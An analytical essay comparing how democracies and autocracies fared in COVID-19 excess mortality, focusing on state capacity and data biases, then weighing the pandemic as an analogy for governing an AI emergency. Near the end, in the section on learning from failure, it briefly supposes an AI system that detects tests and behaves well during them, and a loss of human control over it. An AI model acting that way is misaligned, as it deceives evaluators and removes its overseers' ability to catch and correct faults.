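Elections, which come closest to what most people mean by democracy, had the weakest of the significant links to deaths. This is partly because election scores vary more, from 0 in Iran to 10 in Uruguay, so each point is a smaller share of the range. But even across the whole range, the difference is about 760 deaths per million, compared with about 2,250 for political culture. The political culture rating relies on questions such as whether people want a strong leader who bypasses parliament, and social cohesion or trust could affect both the answers and the deaths. The scores are also from 2020, when they fell in 116 of 167 countries, so the pandemic may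 have influenced the ratings used to explain its death toll.

The evidence from recorded deaths is good enough to reject the large advantage that official figures suggested autocracies had. It gives weaker support to the claim that democracy saved lives, and almost no support to the narrower claim that elections saved lives.

### Hybrid regimes, regions and islands

A linear fit can also obscure the relationship between democracy and deaths. In Neumayer and Plümper's data, official death rates rise with democracy up to a score of about 0.6, around the level of Slovenia, South Africa and Tunisia, and then stop rising. Both official and excess deaths were much lower in the most democratic countries than in those near the middle of the scale. This has encouraged the idea that hybrid regimes did worst, which is plausible in theory because a hybrid government may lack both the coercive power of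 a full autocracy and the courts and newspapers that expose mistakes in a democracy.

Country figures from the 80-country data give this idea only slight support. Ten authoritarian states averaged about 1,290 excess deaths per million in 2020, and ten hybrid regimes, including Bolivia, Georgia and Lebanon, averaged about 1,380. The hybrid average depends heavily on Armenia, which had the highest figure of all. Armenia fought a war with Azerbaijan that autumn, and its excess deaths probably include soldiers. Without Armenia and Azerbaijan, the hybrid average falls to 1,160, below the authoritarian average, which falls to 1,220.

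Region seems to matter more than the difference between hybrid and authoritarian rule. Five of the ten authoritarian states are former Soviet republics, and those five averaged about 1,820 excess deaths per million. The other five (Egypt, Iran, Nicaragua, Oman and Qatar) averaged 750. Eight formerly communist democracies, including Estonia and Bulgaria, averaged about 1,390. Older populations and distrust of officials may explain some of the regional difference, but in a regression that omits region, part of it will appear as an effect of regime type.

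Islands create a similar problem, as New Zealand and Taiwan suggest. The same data include nine island countries, among them Iceland, Jamaica, Japan, Mauritius and the Philippines, which on average had no excess deaths in 2020. The EIU classes all nine as democracies, although Singapore only just qualifies. Unless a regression adjusts for being an island, its estimate of democracy's effect will include some of the benefit of being an island.

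Researchers could go further and ask whether democracy helped more on islands than elsewhere, for example because an elected government can keep public support for closed borders while life inside is normal. They would add an interaction term for democracy and islands:

- Deaths per head = a + b × democracy + c × island + d × (democracy × island) + error

The link between regime type and deaths is b on the mainland and b + d on islands. Estimating d properly requires both democratic and autocratic islands, but few autocratic islands exist, and even fewer publish reliable death records. With nine democratic islands and no autocratic ones, any estimate of d would be largely guesswork.

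### When the deaths are predictions

Estimates can enlarge a small sample by covering countries without death records, but they introduce another bias related to regime type. In Neumayer and Plümper's larger sample, 1,249 of the 2,974 monthly observations (42 percent) were not in the smaller one. These added observations rely on the WHO's predictions, which are too low where a government hid deaths. This helps explain why both the gap and the democratic advantage shrink in the larger sample.

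Narita's figures for excess deaths come from *The Economist*, which faced the same shortage of records. The magazine obtained total deaths for only 84 of the 156 countries with at least a million people, according to its *Covid-19 data*. It estimated the rest using a machine-learning model and more than 100 other indicators. The indicators that may matter include systems of government and media freedom, according to its *Covid-19 death tallies*.

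Using modelled excess deaths to compare regimes is partly circular. If excess deaths tend to rise or fall with press freedom among countries with records, the model uses that pattern to predict deaths in countries without records. A researcher who regresses those predictions on democracy will find the pattern again, and the added countries will seem to confirm it although nobody there has counted any deaths. The model may still give the best available estimate for a single country, but its predictions are not independent evidence about regime type.

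Leaving out predicted deaths avoids the circularity but makes the sample less representative. The 80-country data include only four African countries and omit China, India, Indonesia and Vietnam. They cover only ten authoritarian states, whereas the EIU currently counts about 60. Autocracies that publish monthly deaths may be better organised than those that do not, or they may be more like Russia, which had high excess mortality. The missing countries could therefore change the result in either direction, and statistical adjustment cannot make up for the missing records.

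### Controls and end dates

Some of the adjustments also remove part of the effect researchers want to measure. If democracy halved infections and every infected person faced the same risk of dying, it would also halve deaths. But a regression that compares countries with equal infection rates would find no effect, because it would hold constant what democracy changed. Neumayer and Plümper adjust for infections, vaccination and restrictions, all of which depend on policy, so their coefficient for excess mortality is not the total effect of regime type.

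Controlling for recorded infections causes a second problem, because governments that hide deaths often miss or hide cases too. Their countries then seem to have many excess deaths relative to infections. This makes autocracies look worse in the regression than they would if every country had counted infections equally well, and probably exaggerates both the democratic advantage and the reporting gap. Narita's controls are better in this respect because climate, population density, median age and diabetes were all fixed before the pandemic.

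Income and effective government are harder to classify. Both existed before the virus arrived, but over several decades they may be results of the political system. Holding them constant makes sense for comparing a democracy and an autocracy with equally capable officials, which is the comparison that interests Knutsen and Kolvani, but not for estimating the difference a political system makes over fifty years.

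Most of the studies also stop too early. The 80-country data end in December 2020, the 78-country data in September 2021, and Neumayer and Plümper's data in December 2021. All three exclude both the Omicron wave, which caused most of the COVID-19 deaths in New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan, and the wave that followed the end of zero-COVID in China. Narita's data run to December 2022, so they include only the beginning of China's wave.

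Including all of China's wave would make autocracies look somewhat worse, but the effect on the regressions would depend on how researchers weighted countries. In an unweighted regression, China counts no more than Malta, so roughly a million additional deaths would barely change the fitted line. If researchers weighted countries by population, China and India would dominate the result, and both lack the monthly national death records needed for the comparison.

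## Vietnam, Peru and the role of state capacity

The outcomes in Vietnam and Peru are hard to explain by regime type. Vietnam, a one-party communist state, had hardly any COVID-19 deaths until mid-2021. Peru's elected government locked the country down early, yet its excess mortality was among the highest in the world. State capacity is the most popular explanation for such differences, and researchers have tested it across most countries.

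### Vietnam before and after Delta

Vietnam reported its first infections on 23 January 2020. The government set up a national steering committee under a deputy prime minister, closed schools from the end of the month and stopped incoming international flights in mid-March, according to *Describing the pattern of the COVID-19 epidemic in Vietnam*. Officials traced contacts from F0, an infected person, to F5, someone five links away (Nguyen, Le and Nguyen 2021, *Community-Based Measures to Against the COVID-19*). In the first 100 days, about 200,000 people spent at least two weeks in quarantine, although the country had confirmed only 270 cases (*The First 100 Days of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2*). Those quarantined included many contacts of contacts and people arriving from abroad.

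This approach needed little equipment but a great many reliable local officials. Vietnam had a permanent emergency operations centre and a network of provincial disease control centres, which had already dealt with SARS and avian influenza. *An Overview of Strategies and Response to the COVID-19 Pandemic in Vietnam* (Nguyen, 2024) reports that the government also set up COVID-19 committees at every level from the province down to the commune.

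*How Ho Chi Minh City adapted its care pathway* (Luong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reports that Vietnam had recorded 2,852 cases and 35 deaths by late April 2021, after three waves. Vietnam's press is not free, so outsiders could not easily check these figures. The IHME's estimate for 2020 implies more than three times as many deaths as the official count, but that is still only about one death per 770,000 people. The government also reported a severe epidemic once the virus escaped control, so it is less likely to have been hiding a large one before.

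The Delta variant arrived before Vietnam had vaccinated most of its people. Monthly deaths rose from 18 in May 2021 to 11,487 in August, according to *COVID-19 in Vietnam and Its Impact on Road Trauma*. From 23 July the government locked down about 32 million people, a third of the population, but monthly confirmed cases kept rising until September, when they passed 360,000. Tracing contacts five links out from each infected person is impossible with that many cases. In October the government moved to what it called a "new normal".

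In the IHME estimates used by Baum and colleagues, Vietnam's excess deaths rose from almost nothing in December 2020 to 51 per 100,000 people a year later and 87 by December 2022. Vietnam lost its early advantage over countries such as New Zealand, but its excess deaths per head were still less than a tenth of Peru's, which had reached 947 per 100,000 by then.

### Why Peru's lockdown failed

Peru imposed a strict national lockdown in March 2020, before it had recorded any COVID-19 deaths. *A review of neurological health disparities in Peru* gives one reason why the lockdown did not work. About 70 percent of Peruvian workers are informal, with no formal contract or social insurance, and many could not afford to miss work. Many also lived in crowded neighbourhoods with three generations in one home, so even people who obeyed the rules could catch the virus from a relative who had gone out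 to earn money. The government offered cash transfers, but Peru's social safety net was weaker than those of Brazil and South Africa.

The health system could not cope with the infections that followed. Peru had only 29 intensive care beds per million people before the pandemic, according to *Satisfaction with vaccination services and its relationship to emotional responses*. It also had the fewest ventilators per head in South America, as *COVID-19 pandemic response in South American countries* reports. Medical oxygen, a much simpler treatment, also ran short. *Challenges in the medical oxygen ecosystem of Peru* attributes the shortage to a limited market, a slow government response, and poor organisation and data. Some regional hospitals had no tank for liquid oxygen and relied on cylinders, which an intensive care unit had to replace every four to six hours. In June and July 2020, people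 carried empty cylinders through the streets, looking for somewhere to fill them.

Weak administration also helped the virus spread in Peru. Baum and colleagues report that the government relied on inaccurate tests and had no contact tracing. Peru went through five presidents and twelve health ministers during the pandemic. That turnover was a political failure as much as an administrative one, so incompetent officials are only part of the explanation for Peru's experience.

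The table compares the two countries on the World Bank's governance indicators for 2021, which run from 0 to 100.

| | Vietnam | Peru |
|---|---|---|
| Government effectiveness | 62 | 41 |
| Rule of law | 49 | 33 |
| Control of corruption | 47 | 29 |
| Regulatory quality | 38 | 55 |
| Voice and accountability | 13 | 54 |

Vietnam scores higher than Peru on three of the four measures closest to state capacity and far lower on the measure closest to democracy. Peru was richer, with income per head of about $13,400 in 2019 against Vietnam's $8,400, so poverty does not explain the difference. However, the scores partly reflect experts' opinions in the middle of the pandemic, and each government's performance at the time may have influenced them.

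Singapore is a more extreme case of a capable state that is not a full democracy. It holds regular elections, and the EIU narrowly classes it as a democracy, but Knutsen and Kolvani mention it among the autocracies that seemed to act quickly. By late July 2021 it had fewer than 1 official COVID-19 death per 100,000 people, according to *Explaining international differences in excess mortality due to Covid-19* (Brown, Dattilo and Rockey, 2025). Singapore is also a rich island city with experience of SARS, so it is hard to say how much credit its officials deserve.

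Other countries fit the capacity explanation badly. The United States and Britain had high death tolls despite scoring 88 and 87 for government effectiveness. Nigeria scores 14, but its estimated toll by the end of 2022 was only 66 per 100,000. Nigeria's population is young and its estimate comes largely from a model, but the American and British figures are reliable. A handful of cases can support conflicting theories, so the larger comparisons are useful.

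### Democracy and capacity together

Knutsen and Kolvani studied up to 175 countries, using *The Economist*'s estimates of excess deaths up to September 2021. They measured democracy with V-Dem's Polyarchy index, and state capacity with V-Dem's ratings of whether public officials follow the law and treat similar cases alike. They rescaled the state capacity ratings to run from 0 (Libya) to 1 (Denmark). They chose this measure of capacity because a government can carry out almost any policy better if its officials apply the rules without favouritism.

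After adjustment for income, population, density, life expectancy and the share of people over 65, democracy had no clear average link to excess deaths, but state capacity had a strong one. Going from the lowest to the highest state capacity was associated with about 320 fewer excess deaths per 100,000 people (margin of error roughly 170 to 475). This is a very large difference, since the average country had 182 excess deaths per 100,000, but few countries have capacity as low as Libya's or as high as Denmark's. A more typical difference of one standard deviation was associated with about 74 fewer excess deaths per 100,000.

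Knutsen and Kolvani argue that a government needs both the will to save lives and the ability to do so. Elections supply the will and capable officials supply the ability, so each should be worth more when the other is present. They tested this by adding an interaction term:

- Excess deaths per 100,000 = 354.1 × democracy + 138.7 × capacity − 876.4 × (democracy × capacity) + controls

The interaction term is zero if either score is zero, and it subtracts the full 876 deaths only if both scores are 1. The table shows what the equation implies for the four extreme combinations, compared with an otherwise similar autocracy with the weakest administration.

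| | Full autocracy | Full democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest capacity | 0 | +354 |
| Highest capacity | +139 | −384 |

The bottom-right figure is the sum of all three coefficients. The +139 for a capable autocracy is not statistically distinguishable from zero, so it is not evidence that good officials made autocracies deadlier.

Most of these combinations of democracy and capacity scores match no real country, and the predictions are too extreme to take literally. Among full democracies, the predicted gap between the lowest and highest capacity is 738 deaths per 100,000, which is larger than the actual gap of 667 between the worst and best countries of any kind. The same equation gives more believable results for countries one standard deviation above or below the average on each score. Compared with a country that is low on both, a country high only on democracy is predicted to have 81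 more deaths per 100,000, one high only on capacity 49 fewer, and one high on both 170 fewer.

Democracy was associated with significantly fewer deaths only in countries with a state capacity score of about 0.6 or higher, roughly the level of Mexico or Poland. In the weakest states, it was associated with more deaths. Knutsen and Kolvani found a similar pattern when they replaced their capacity measure with a broader index by Hanson and Sigman that combines many indicators.

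The finding about the weakest states may be partly an artefact. If the predicted tolls for weak autocracies without death records are too low, democracies with equally weak administrations will look worse by comparison. The main regressions also do not adjust for region, and Latin America has many elected governments with weak administrations and very high death tolls. Some of the harm that appears to come from combining democracy with weak administration could be due to something else about Latin America.

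Circularity is also a problem here, because *The Economist*'s model uses V-Dem's democracy scores. Knutsen and Kolvani's appendix provides a check, using excess deaths based on official records in 81 countries. Moving from the lowest to the highest state capacity was still associated with 177 fewer deaths per 100,000, and democracy again had no link to excess deaths. The average benefit of capacity is therefore fairly well supported. The interaction between capacity and democracy is less certain, because testing it requires data from weak states, which are the least likely to have such records.

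Knutsen and Kolvani's results support the claim that democracies with high state capacity did best on average. Their conclusion that this combination is necessary to prevent similar crises goes too far, since Singapore did well without being a full democracy and their data end before Omicron.

### Averaging over many models

Knutsen and Kolvani had to choose which variables to adjust for, and another team might reasonably choose differently. Brown and colleagues tried to avoid this problem with Bayesian model averaging. With 29 possible explanations, each of which can be in or out of a regression, there are more than 500 million possible regressions. Instead of picking one, the method gives each a weight and averages over them:

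- Weight of a model = (prior probability × fit to the data) ÷ the sum of the same product for all models
- Inclusion probability of a variable = the sum of the weights of all models that contain it

Brown and colleagues gave models with few variables a higher prior probability, which is how plausible a model is before anyone looks at the data. Their measure of fit also penalises unnecessary complexity. Suppose age and corruption were the only candidate variables. If the model with neither got a weight of 5 percent, age alone 50 percent, corruption alone 5 percent and both together 40 percent, the inclusion probability would be 90 percent for age and 45 percent for corruption. In practice there are too many models to calculate, so a computer samples from them.

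Brown and colleagues applied this method to WHO estimates of excess mortality in 162 countries in 2020, before vaccines could affect the results. They first considered only conditions that change slowly. Median age had an inclusion probability of 0.97, land borders 0.79 and sea borders 0.67. More land borders were associated with higher excess mortality and more sea borders with lower, which fits the advantage that islands had.

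Rule of law came next at just under 0.5, followed by control of corruption at 0.45. These figures understate the two measures' combined importance. Countries with little corruption usually also have strong rule of law, so a good model needs only one of the measures, and the weight is split between them. A country one standard deviation higher on rule of law had about 24 fewer excess deaths per 100,000. Accountability, the measure closest to democracy, scored 0.21, which is no better than chance.

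When Brown and colleagues widened the list to 45 variables, rule of law rose to nearly 1 and sea borders stayed high at 0.58, while control of corruption and the other measures of government quality weakened. The evidence is therefore stronger for rule of law than for control of corruption, but the two are so closely related that it would be unwise to give the difference much weight.

In the same models, countries that scored higher on the Global Health Security Index, a measure of preparedness for epidemics, had more excess deaths. Preparedness surely did not cause those deaths. Brown and colleagues suggest that countries at greater risk may have prepared more. Rich countries also have better death records, and the WHO's predictions may be too low for poor ones. Rich countries tend to score well on both preparedness and rule of law, so if the result for preparedness is distorted, the result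 for rule of law could be too.

Adding governments' pandemic restrictions to the models barely changed the importance of rule of law, and most of the restrictions had inclusion probabilities close to zero. Brown and colleagues infer that how well governments carried out their policies mattered more than which policies they chose, and Peru's lockdown fits that idea. But the models used average restrictions over the year, which don't show whether a government acted early or late, so the result is weak evidence that the choice of policy was unimportant.

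### Trust and development

Competent officials still need people to cooperate. In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, Bollyky and colleagues (2022) compared infection and fatality rates in 177 countries up to September 2021. Neither preparedness scores nor health-care capacity was associated with lower rates of infection or death, but infection rates were lower where trust was higher and corruption was lower. If the relationship between trust and infections is causal, raising trust in government everywhere to at least Denmark's level would have cut infections worldwide by about 13 percent, and raising trust in other people to Denmark's level would have cut them by about 40 percent (range 24 to 51 percent).

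In the surveys Baum and colleagues cite, only 5 percent of Peruvians say that most people can be trusted, compared with 28 percent of Vietnamese and 34 percent of Singaporeans. People who trust their neighbours may be more willing to stay at home because they expect others to do the same. But trust did not guarantee a low death toll in the United States or Britain, where 40 percent of Americans and 46 percent of Britons say that most people can be trusted. Trust in government was almost the same in the United States and South Korea in 2020, at about 53 percent.

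Trust is also hard to separate from capacity. People have good reason to trust honest and competent officials, so good administration may save lives partly by building trust. Trust may also make administration more effective, since officials can more easily carry out policies that people accept. The 40 percent estimate is better read as a sign that trust was important than as a forecast of what a government could achieve by raising it.

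Nenoff and colleagues asked how well a country's level and type of development predicted its excess mortality. They condensed about 500 social and economic indicators into ten dimensions, then gave these to a machine-learning model along with health risks and pandemic data such as reported cases and vaccinations. The model explained about half of the variation in excess mortality between countries. The ten dimensions accounted for roughly half of the model's predictive power, pandemic data for about 40 percent and health risks such as diabetes for most of the rest. Upper-middle-income countries had higher excess mortality than either richer or poorer ones. Peru is an upper-middle-income country, but Nenoff and colleagues left it out because its figures were so extreme.

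They illustrate the importance of development by comparing Germany and Russia, which reported similar numbers of cases. Germany's excess mortality was 7 percent in 2020 and 14 percent in 2021, while Russia's was 21 and 46 percent. The model attributes much of this difference to Russia's economic structure. But Russia's death figures were badly distorted, and its case counts may have been too. If Russia had many more infections than it reported, the model would wrongly attribute deaths from a larger epidemic to its economy. The ten dimensions also combine so many factors that they cannot show whether better officials, higher incomes or different work would have saved the most lives.

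### Is capacity separate from democracy?

All these comparisons depend on treating good administration as separate from regime type, and there are strong reasons to do so. Vietnam has more effective officials than Peru but much less political freedom, so the two clearly don't always go together. Knutsen and Kolvani also criticise earlier research that linked the EIU's scores to lower excess mortality, because those scores partly measure the quality of officials. Estimating whether elections would help a country if its civil service stayed the same requires separating the two effects.

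The opposite argument is that rule of law is part of what makes a democracy liberal. A liberal democracy is supposed to have courts that can stop its rulers from breaking the law. Impartial administration is not a requirement of democracy in the same way, but a free press can expose officials who favour their relatives, and voters can remove the politicians who protect them. If democracy produces better officials, and better officials save lives, those lives should count as a benefit of democracy. A regression that holds administration constant removes them:

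- Total effect of democracy = direct effect + (effect of democracy on capacity × effect of capacity on deaths)

If, for illustration, becoming fully democratic raised a country's capacity score by 0.3, Knutsen and Kolvani's estimates would give a direct effect of −20 deaths per 100,000 and an indirect effect of 0.3 × −323, or −97. The total would be 117 fewer deaths per 100,000, but their regression would show only the direct effect of 20, which is statistically insignificant.

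Knutsen and Kolvani do not adjust for vaccination or pandemic restrictions because regime type affects both, and they warn that the numbers of doctors and hospital beds may be "bad controls" for the same reason. But they do not apply the same caution to impartial administration, which they measured in 2019, the same year as democracy.

State capacity could also have come before democracy. Some states built professional civil services long before most of their people could vote, and a well-run state may help a new democracy survive. In that case capacity is a confounder, and an analysis that omits it would attribute the effects of an older bureaucracy to democracy. Scores from a single year cannot show which came first. A better test would follow countries over decades to see whether officials became more impartial after democratization, and whether countries that already had good officials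 were more likely to become democratic.

In Knutsen and Kolvani's data, the simple correlation between democracy and excess deaths, before adjusting for state capacity, is only −0.11. This probably understates any benefit from democracy, because democracies tend to have older populations, but it gives little reason to think that adjusting for capacity hides a very large benefit.

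## How far a pandemic resembles an AI emergency

Evidence on whether elections or capable officials saved more lives during COVID-19 is relevant to artificial intelligence only if an AI emergency would test governments in similar ways. Such an emergency could take very different forms. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026) lists misuse, such as designing a pathogen with a model's help; malfunctions, such as an autonomous weapon attacking the wrong target; and failures that spread because banks, hospitals and food suppliers all depend on a few AI companies. A pathogen designed with AI could cause a pandemic, and the experience of 2020 would then apply directly to the response. For the other emergencies, COVID-19 is only an analogy, and people have disagreed since 2020 about how good it is.

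### Wasted warnings

*Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), by the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna, drew a pessimistic lesson from the first months of the pandemic. In a slow takeoff, AI transforms the economy over years instead of suddenly. Krakovna used the researcher Paul Christiano's definition, in which world output doubles over a full four years before it first doubles within a single year. A slow takeoff sounds safer than a sudden one because institutions could learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree in time that there was a serious problem.

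Governments had similar advantages in early 2020, with experience of SARS and at least a month of warning while the virus spread in China. Most Western governments did not use that month to stock up on protective equipment or expand testing, and people were still comparing the virus to flu in March. The lessons of SARS also did not fully apply, because people without symptoms could spread the new virus. Krakovna concluded that a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improved.

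Taiwan and South Korea don't fit this account, since both had learned from earlier outbreaks and acted early. Their example suggests that governments can learn from a smaller disaster if it was recent, painful and similar to the next one. Krakovna later added that Britain put off a lockdown against the Alpha variant to avoid cancelling Christmas, but that governments generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus.

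Other researchers replied that AI should be easier to handle than the virus. One argued that the pandemic caused unfamiliar problems, such as every country running short of masks at once, while the causes of dangerous AI behaviour would change little as systems became more powerful. This argument is weak because a mask shortage was easy to predict, and the researcher conceded that governments had also failed at known problems.

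The same critic argued more convincingly that the two months or so most institutions took to act, from mid-January to mid-March 2020, was too slow for the virus but would be quick if they had several years to deal with AI. But a gradual danger may never create the sense of crisis that finally made governments act in March. AI has also advanced so fast since 2020 that nobody can now count on having several years.

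AI companies can also decide not to build or release a dangerous system, and no one had a comparable option with the virus. Krakovna answered that governments can prevent some pandemics too, by reducing contact with wild animals and making laboratories safer. But those measures only make a pandemic less likely, whereas AI developers could in principle avoid creating the hazard at all.

Another critic thought the pandemic looked more like a sudden takeoff, because the virus appeared from nowhere. Krakovna partly agreed, and suggested that the response in 2020 resembles a takeoff lasting months, while the poor preparation of earlier years resembles a slow one. This distinction matters for comparing regimes because most of the evidence comes from 2020 to 2022. It concerns how governments behave once an emergency has begun, so we can learn little from it about whether democracies or autocracies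 prepare better.

### A test of whether governments can improve

Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, were even more pessimistic in 2022. After the pandemic began, Soares had urged people worried about AI to practise by getting governments to take biological risks seriously. One target was gain-of-function research, which includes experiments that make pathogens more contagious or deadly. Few people profit from it and a pandemic had just killed millions, yet governments had not agreed to ban it. Soares expected AI to be much harder, because enormous economic interests favour rushing ahead and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract.

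Bensinger argued that controlling advanced AI would require at least one government to perform better than any ever has. He saw the pandemic as a rare chance to test whether advocates could bring about that kind of improvement. They had achieved little, so he thought it unwise to rely on plans that need governments to do much better.

Critics pointed to threats that governments had handled well, such as the year 2000 computer bug and the security of Soviet nuclear weapons after the Cold War. Others thought it was too early to judge, since campaigns for major laws often take six to ten years. One person who had worked on pandemic policy in Britain had found the policy easy to influence.

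Gain-of-function research is also a doubtful test of how governments respond to a disaster. The pandemic is a strong reason to ban it only if the virus came from a laboratory, and the WHO's advisers found that the evidence favoured an animal origin. What governments did about late warnings is a fairer test, because almost everyone agreed that these were a problem. That record mostly supports Soares and Bensinger, since the WHO still cannot send inspectors into a country without its government's permission.

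### Rules that follow a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for the London policy institute Chatham House, are more hopeful about what governments might do after a disaster. They think binding international rules for AI are nearly impossible now, partly because the United States and China each want an advantage over the other. They think it may take a crisis to change this. They compare COVID-19 with the financial crisis of 2007–08 and the 2017 WannaCry attack, in which attackers used malicious software to lock computer files and demanded payment.

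In the financial crisis, all major economies suffered at once, officials understood how bank failures spread, and central banks already had the power to act. Governments then created the Financial Stability Board and stricter international rules on bank capital. WannaCry led Britain to centralise its response to cyberattacks but produced few international rules. COVID-19 led to few lasting international arrangements. Wilkinson and colleagues blame this on disputes over the origin of the virus, distrust of experts and the weakness of the WHO. They recommend drafting AI agreements in advance, giving government AI safety institutes formal emergency roles and setting up hotlines between governments.

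Wilkinson and colleagues argue that crises produce better rules where institutions already exist, but three hand-picked cases cannot establish which conditions matter, and the pandemic fits the theory less well than it seems to. Before the outbreak, the WHO already had binding rules with 24-hour deadlines, which is more than any global body has for AI. Those rules failed largely because a government could withhold evidence without penalty. An AI treaty drafted in advance would have the same fault if it relied on governments and companies to report on themselves.

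### Speed and the cost of delay

The comparison reached a much wider audience in February 2026 through *Something big is happening in AI*, an essay by Matt Shumer, the head of an AI company. Shumer (2026) likened the moment to February 2020, when few people foresaw how much would change in the next three weeks. Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, objected that COVID-19 acted independently of human institutions, while markets, regulation and organisational inertia shape what AI does. TBPN Digest's *Is something big happening?* (2026) summarises a similar objection from the hosts of a technology show, who expected AI to affect one sector at a time instead of threatening everyone at once.

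Institutions affected the outcome of the pandemic more than Pavón suggests, as the death tolls in New Zealand and the United States show. The objections are also stronger for jobs and business than for misuse, because large organisations are often slow to adopt new software, while a criminal can use AI for a cyberattack without waiting for approval.

The cost of a delay depends on how fast the danger grows:

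- Growth during a delay = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

A column carried in Hot Air's *We are about to find out how robust civilization is* (March 2020) noted that cases outside China were rising tenfold roughly every ten days, which means they were doubling about every three days. The nearest equivalent for AI is the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

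| | Delay | Doublings | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases, doubling every 3 days | 3 weeks | 7 | 128 times |
| AI task length, doubling every 3.6 months | 3 weeks | 0.2 | 1.1 times |
| AI task length, doubling every 3.6 months | 6 months | 1.7 | 3.2 times |

The figure of 128 assumes that nothing slows the virus. In the Southampton model of China's first wave, a three-week delay multiplied cases by 18, equivalent to doubling about every five days. The AI figure is also uncertain. METR's original estimate of the long-run trend was a doubling every six to seven months, which implies growth of about 1.9 times in six months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that different ways of handling the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. If the latest estimate is equally robust, growth over six months would be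 about 2.9 to 3.6 times.

On any of these estimates, a government that takes three extra weeks to decide falls much less far behind AI progress than it would behind an epidemic. Autocracies would therefore gain little from acting a few weeks sooner on AI development, even if they reliably did so. Delay matters more with legislation, because a major law can take three years. If the present pace held for that long, task length would double ten times, growing about a thousandfold.

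### Why task length is not harm

Every additional infection carries some risk of death, so 128 times as many cases will usually mean many more deaths a few weeks later. But a longer time horizon means only that a model can complete harder tasks. Any harm it causes depends on what people ask it to do, whether its safeguards work and whether it does what they intend.

The measure also covers a narrow range of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear goals that a computer can check. In a January post, METR (2026) noted that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer visually. It also warned that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work AI can automate. Some tasks are worth handing over only if a model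 succeeds at least 98 percent of the time.

AI models can perform much worse in real work than METR's measure suggests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on that measure with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The estimated length of tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

Successive doublings of AI time horizons are also not equally difficult. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

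The danger from AI could rise abruptly if a new model could help someone finish a weapon when earlier models could not. An AI incident could also unfold far faster than the technology advances. The WannaCry computer worm infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, which no virus that spreads through human contact could do. It stopped spreading that evening, after a researcher registered a domain name. An AI emergency might also end, well or badly, before any cabinet had met to discuss it.

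### Who creates the hazard and who profits

Unless the pandemic began with a laboratory accident, nobody made the virus, and hardly anyone gained from its spread. Lockdowns cost businesses money, so many pressed governments to reopen, but they would have been better off if the virus had never existed. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, exists because companies spend heavily to build it. Wilkinson and colleagues cite an industry estimate that the largest cloud companies would spend $527 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026. By comparison, the European Union set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI law.

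Even rival governments had a common interest in controlling the virus, because no country became stronger by having more infections. But governments want AI, and one that slows its own companies may fear helping a rival. Voters may also value AI products more than they fear a disaster that has not happened. Elections give leaders a reason to protect people from a visible danger, but they may give much less reason to restrain a profitable industry because of a danger that voters cannot see.

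### Seeing and counting the harm

The virus was hard to see at first, but crowded hospitals soon made the danger obvious. AI is already visible in daily life, and one of Krakovna's critics expected its effects to be as obvious as those of cars. Krakovna replied that familiarity could also mislead people, because those with harmless household robots might conclude that fears about more powerful systems were overblown.

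The most serious failures may also happen where outsiders cannot see them. Wilkinson and colleagues note that private companies control most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail. In Wuhan, officials and hospitals held the early evidence and had reason to stay silent. AI companies can have similar reasons in both democracies and autocracies, but journalists and courts have more power to expose them in a democracy.

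Counting deaths from all causes exposed hidden COVID-19 deaths, but there is no equivalent method for AI harms. No office routinely records every cyberattack, accident or fraud in which AI played a part, and nobody has a reliable figure for how many would have happened without AI. An AI disaster that killed enough people would show up in excess mortality, but only afterwards, and the total would not identify AI as the cause.

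What AI can do is hard to measure. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that nobody has a scale for it with equal units, like the degrees on a thermometer. METR's tests are more independent than companies' own reports, but they do not cover every model. In May 2026 METR warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and it has since had to use harder ones.

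Early comparisons of countries' COVID-19 deaths mistakenly relied on official counts. Comparisons of AI incidents could repeat that mistake if there is no independent count, because a country whose AI companies disclose many incidents might look more dangerous than one whose companies disclose none.

### Learning from failure

Governments had many chances to learn during the pandemic because the virus returned in waves and nearly 200 countries tried different policies. A government that handled one outbreak badly could usually do better in the next.

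Ordinary AI failures may be even easier to learn from. Developers can rerun a test thousands of times, retrain a model and update every copy they host, though they cannot recall a model people have already downloaded. Some of Krakovna's critics expected the serious problems to appear first in weaker systems, where people could still fix them. That is plausible for faults that grow gradually, but less so for a system capable enough to detect tests and behave well during them. If people permanently lost control of such a system, they could not use what they learned to handle a second wave better, as they can in a pandemic.

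### Two countries instead of 150

The largest studies of the pandemic estimate average differences between democracies and autocracies across more than 150 countries. But the companies that build frontier AI are overwhelmingly in the United States and China, so an average effect of regime type may reveal little about either country.

In Knutsen and Kolvani's data, the correlation between democracy and excess deaths was −0.11, which means that differences in democracy accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation in death rates. Even if the average difference between democracies and autocracies were well established, individual countries could still differ widely from it.

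Democracies with capable officials did best on average, but the United States and China did not fit this pattern. The United States scores highly for government effectiveness, yet on most estimates it had at least three times as many excess deaths per head as China. This does not show that China would manage AI better, because the two countries also differ in how much power local governments have, how much people trust officials and who was in charge in 2020. With only two cases, no statistical method can separate the effects of these differences from the effect of regime type.

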